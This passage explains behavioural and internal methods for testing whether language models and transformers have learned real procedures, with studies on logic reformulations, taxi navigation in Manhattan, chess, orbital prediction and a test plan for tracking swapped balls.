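A tester can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same or alter it predictably, then compares the two outputs. For instance, a model that adds correctly should give the same answer for 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, and an answer one higher for 48 + 38.

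*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to logic questions. One change replaces a statement with its contrapositive, so "if it rained, the road is wet" becomes "if the road is not wet, it did not rain". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. Turning on reasoning raised its consistency to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent 86.6% of the time, and reasoning did not improve this.

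Consistency is a stricter standard than accuracy because one wrong answer in any version counts as a failure. But a model that answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would still answer all ten correctly about 90% of the time, so occasional slips can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's result. *LGMT* (2026) tested 20 kinds of change that preserve a question's logic and also found inconsistent answers in six models.

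Such changes can also separate input length from task difficulty. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) pads a state-tracking problem with up to 256 updates that have no effect. The input becomes much longer, but the answer and the steps needed to find it stay the same.

### Different routes to the same place

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test whether models had learned the rules of a system with a finite number of states. A common test at the time checked whether a model's next token was legal, for example a permitted move in a board game.

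Vafa and colleagues show that a model can nearly always make legal moves without having learned anything about the board. Suppose two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A model that ignores every earlier move and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

They proposed two tests that look further ahead:

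- Do two histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations? If one taxi goes north and then east, and another goes east and then north to the same corner, any legal route onward for one is legal for the other.
- Does the model distinguish different states? For any two that differ in what can follow, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be many moves long.

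A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main tests. The same-state score falls when the model accepts a continuation after one history but not the other. The different-state test measures recall, the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision, the share of the model's differences that are real.

### The taxi model

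The researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
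|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with random changes | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages are rounded, and no model was perfect. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points. But when the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

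MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the one trained on random walks was far more robust. It produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random detours. When detours replaced three-quarters of its turns, its routes were valid 74% of the time with random detours and 51% with the legal turns the model had rated least likely. Training on random routes may help because they include turns a sensible driver would never take.

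The same problem appeared in other tasks. A model trained on championship Othello games did badly on both tests, while one trained on random games did well. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but its same-state score was only 0.21.

### What the errors suggest

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the real streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

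Errors that follow a pattern rule out random slips, but not other faults in using a correct map. A driver with a perfect map will also make such errors if they are wrong about which corner they have reached.

Patterns in the errors can still help explain why a network fails. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained networks to predict the result of an action in simple artificial worlds. Of the wrong answers, 64% were the result of a different action taken from the same state. This suggests that the networks often identified the state correctly but confused the actions.

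Testers can also search for inputs that cause errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small transformers on chess games. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the most games chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The researchers then made each model play against a program that looked for the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply.

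One of these models had learned to predict the next token in ten million random games. The program forced it into an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. An opponent that always made the move the model rated least likely, the same method used for the taxi detours, succeeded in only 52%, so those detours were a fairly weak test.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more reliable, as the program beat it less than 40% of the time. The program's success rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves. The model had apparently done better in the earlier games partly because familiar openings kept it close to its training data.

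Many of the chess models also failed suddenly after 150 moves, the longest game length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models did not represent the board independently of the game's length. But the models use the GPT-2 design, which has no trained position vectors beyond the training length, and this could also explain the failure.

### Checking and editing the steps

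For a list of swaps, a program can check the trace by applying each swap to the order on the previous line and comparing the result with the next line. But a valid trace does not prove that the model used those steps.

To test whether a model relies on a line of its written working, the tester edits that line so that a different answer should follow, removes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the final answer changes to match the edit, the model relied on that line or on later lines derived from it.

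If the answer stays the same after the edit, the model may have computed it without the written steps, or it may have corrected the error. The next line often shows which. If that line returns to the original, correct order, the model has repaired the error. If it continues from the edited order and the model still reaches the original answer, the model has probably not used its trace. A tester should edit the trace at several points, because a model may depend on some steps and not others.

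Even a perfect result on this test doesn't show that the model learned a working procedure, since it may be faithfully following a rule that fails on longer inputs. The test also can't be run on models whose developers hide the reasoning or don't let users edit it.

### Retraining on a related task

Another approach is to train the model on a little new data and see what it learns, which requires permission to retrain the model but no knowledge of its internals. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions and were much more accurate than repeating the last position.

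Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a planet and its sun from their masses and the distance between them. The researchers retrained the model to predict this force, giving it the correct value for 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system. Its predictions were poor. They then retrained it on many more solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on one of the masses, *m*<sub>1</sub>, through the expression cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

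In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random starting vector, so neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors. After training, the vectors represented space only roughly, which made distances hard to work out.

The researchers trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make the networks robust to small errors. The networks' representations depended on how many earlier positions they received. Probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from networks given 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly from networks given two. In each case, the probes recovered the other quantity less accurately. Networks given more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

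In these simulations, planets do not affect one another, so each orbit is an ellipse, and fitting an ellipse to past positions is a correct way to predict the next one. The test with forces can show that a model has not learned Newton's law, but not that it lacks a procedure for predicting these orbits. A model that fits ellipses would still have trouble if a second star disturbed the orbit. The evidence for both methods comes from probes, so it shows what information the networks contained, but not whether they used it.

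### Looking for the map inside the network

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to work out the order of several objects after a series of rearrangements. They combined probes with activation patching and found two methods that the transformers used.

Some networks merged neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, the method described earlier for swapped cups. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used merging to choose among the rest. One method sometimes worked much better than the other on long sequences, and chance largely determined which one a network learned. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step tracking inside the networks.

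Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, used similar methods on the random-walk taxi model and found a highly accurate map. The model's internal vectors identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the position represented inside it to another intersection that was also one turn from the destination but required a different turn. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

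The model's errors came mainly from tracking its position incorrectly. The network represents thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can become active. This happened more often on unusual routes. In the tests used to draw the map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

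The same-state test also measures how well a model handles long continuations. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model had the correct position at the end of every route, but 94 pairs failed the test because it had trouble on the long continuations that followed. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after each move, the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

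The random-walk model therefore had a good map, contrary to what Vafa and colleagues concluded. But it made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test routes, so it did not have a working procedure for getting around Manhattan. The behavioural tests detected a real failure but misleadingly suggested that the cause was a poor map. The original conclusion holds up better for the models trained on shortest routes, because their vectors reliably identified fewer than a fifth of intersections.

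In chess, by contrast, Balogh and Jelasity could read the board from their models, but the information seemed to have little effect on the moves. When their attacks on the probe led to an illegal move, that move was usually also illegal on the board the probe had read. However, they looked only at the last layer, and the taxi model's map was clearest in the middle of the network, so an earlier layer of the chess models might contain board information that does affect their moves.

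### A test plan for five balls

These tests can be used together. Suppose five balls, A to E, are under five cups in a row. Each line of the problem swaps the contents of two cups, and the model has to give the final order. Five is a useful number because a large class of state-tracking tasks can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five or more objects, as Li and colleagues note.

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a random guess is right 0.8% of the time. But an order that can be reached in an even number of swaps can't be reached in an odd number, so only 60 orders are possible for a given number of swaps. A model that only counts the lines and guesses among those 60 could therefore be right about 1.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time if the question were about only one ball, so the plan is to ask about all five.

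The plan has five parts:

- Lengths. Use 300 random lists each of 10, 100 and 1,000 swaps, and 100 lists of 10,000. With no errors, the failure rate is probably below 1% for the first three lengths and below 3% for the last. Writing every order takes about ten tokens per swap, so the longest problems need an output limit well above 100,000 tokens. Count unfinished answers separately.
- Wordings. Present the same 100-swap lists as balls under cups, values in spreadsheet cells and variables in a program.
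- A swap and its reversal. In each list of 100 swaps, choose a line such as "swap cups 1 and 3". Add "swap cups 2 and 4" both before and after it. The two added swaps cancel out, so the answer must stay the same. As controls, give the model the original list twice and test it on ordinary lists of 102 swaps.
- An extra swap. Add one swap at the end of the list. Exactly two balls must change places in the answer. This catches a model that gives the same order whatever the question.
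- An edited step. At line 50 of a correct trace, exchange two balls, remove the rest and let the model continue. The later swaps move whatever is under the cups, so those two balls must also be exchanged in the final order. Unlike in iGSM, no coincidence can hide the effect of the edit.

With 300 lists, a rise in changed answers from 2% to 24% would be unmistakable, but a rise from 2% to 4% could easily be chance.

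### Two invented results

Suppose that two models produce these results:

| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 swaps correct | 100% | 100% |
| 100 swaps correct | 99% | 99% |
| 1,000 swaps correct | 90% | 2% |
| 10,000 swaps correct | 37% | 2% |
| 100 swaps correct, worst wording | 98% | 41% |
| Ordinary lists of 102 swaps correct | 99% | 99% |
| Answer changed when the same list was repeated | 2% | 2% |
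| Answer changed after adding a swap and its reversal | 2% | 24% |
| Extra swap changed the answer correctly | 98% | 95% |
| Answer followed the edited step | 97% | 12% |

Model C behaves like a model with a general method that makes about one error in every 10,000 swaps. The wording hardly matters, the cancelling swaps make no difference, and the answer depends on the written steps. If errors are independent, its accuracy would be 99% at 100 swaps, 90% at 1,000 and 37% at 10,000, so it is still too unreliable for tasks that need a correct answer after 10,000 swaps.

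Model C could also have a weakness that random lists would almost never reveal, such as losing track of a ball that stays in place for 50 swaps. A random swap leaves a given ball where it is with probability 0.6, so the chance of 50 such swaps in a row is about one in 100 billion. To test for this weakness, someone would have to deliberately build lists in which a ball stays in place that long.

Model D is just as good at 100 swaps, but its accuracy at 1,000 is close to what counting lines and guessing would give. If it does only that, nearly all of its wrong orders, rather than about half, will be among the 60 that are possible after that number of swaps. Its reliance on familiar wording and its reaction to the cancelling swaps also suggest that it uses a shortcut.

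The edited steps suggest that model D computes the answer to a 100-swap problem inside the network and relies little on the steps it writes. A single pass can do this only up to some length, which would fit the collapse at 1,000 swaps. Before accepting this explanation, the tester should read the lines after each edit to see whether the model was correcting the edits, and check that the output limit did not cause the collapse.

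### Answers that come with a check

Sometimes we need a correct answer and don't care how the model found it. A program can check a sorted list by confirming that it is in order and contains the same items as the original. A simulator can check a Tower of Hanoi solution by replaying the moves. If the answer passes, we can trust it even if the model used a shortcut or guessed.

Testing a program gives weaker assurance than a proof that covers every case, because the program may still fail on inputs nobody tried. For example, a model might write a program for tracking swapped cups that gives the right order for 1,000 lists of swaps but mishandles a line that swaps a cup with itself. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the main remaining risks are that the formal statement doesn't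 match what people intended or that the checker has a bug.

The AI-produced Navier–Stokes proof from 2026, mentioned earlier, is an example. Mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, because its correctness depends only on the argument. But a correct proof doesn't show how the model found the argument, or whether it could prove a similar theorem or add two 1,000-digit numbers.

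### Can behaviour alone establish a procedure?

Behaviour can show that a procedure is missing. A single illegal chess move in a legal position proves that a model does not always follow the rules, though it doesn't show why.

Showing that a model has a working procedure is much harder than showing that it lacks one. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model has fully recovered the rules of a finite-state system if and only if it accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every possible history, so behaviour is enough in principle. But the number of possible histories is unlimited, and their game with 1,000 rows shows that being right after nearly all of them can be very weak evidence that a model has recovered the rules. A limited set of tests could settle the question if we knew that the model worked like a machine with only a few states, but we have no such guarantee for a large transformer.

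Beckmann and colleagues object that "a model's behavior underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it". Their taxi results are good evidence for this, since the same illegal turns could come from having a bad map or from losing track of position on a good map. The distinction matters for repairing the model or predicting when it will fail again.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues prefer behavioural tests because the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model acts on new data. Experiments on activations also use a limited number of inputs. The taxi model would have passed a test of whether it had and used an accurate internal map, yet it still took illegal turns.

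Behavioural tests give a direct estimate of how often a model fails on the kinds of input tested, which is enough for many practical decisions. Only an account of the computation can give a reason to expect success on untested inputs, and it has to cover the whole computation, including how errors build up. Such an account may be feasible for a network with 280 parameters, like the one Ito and colleagues trained to evaluate nested expressions. The accounts of large models described earlier cover only parts of the computation.
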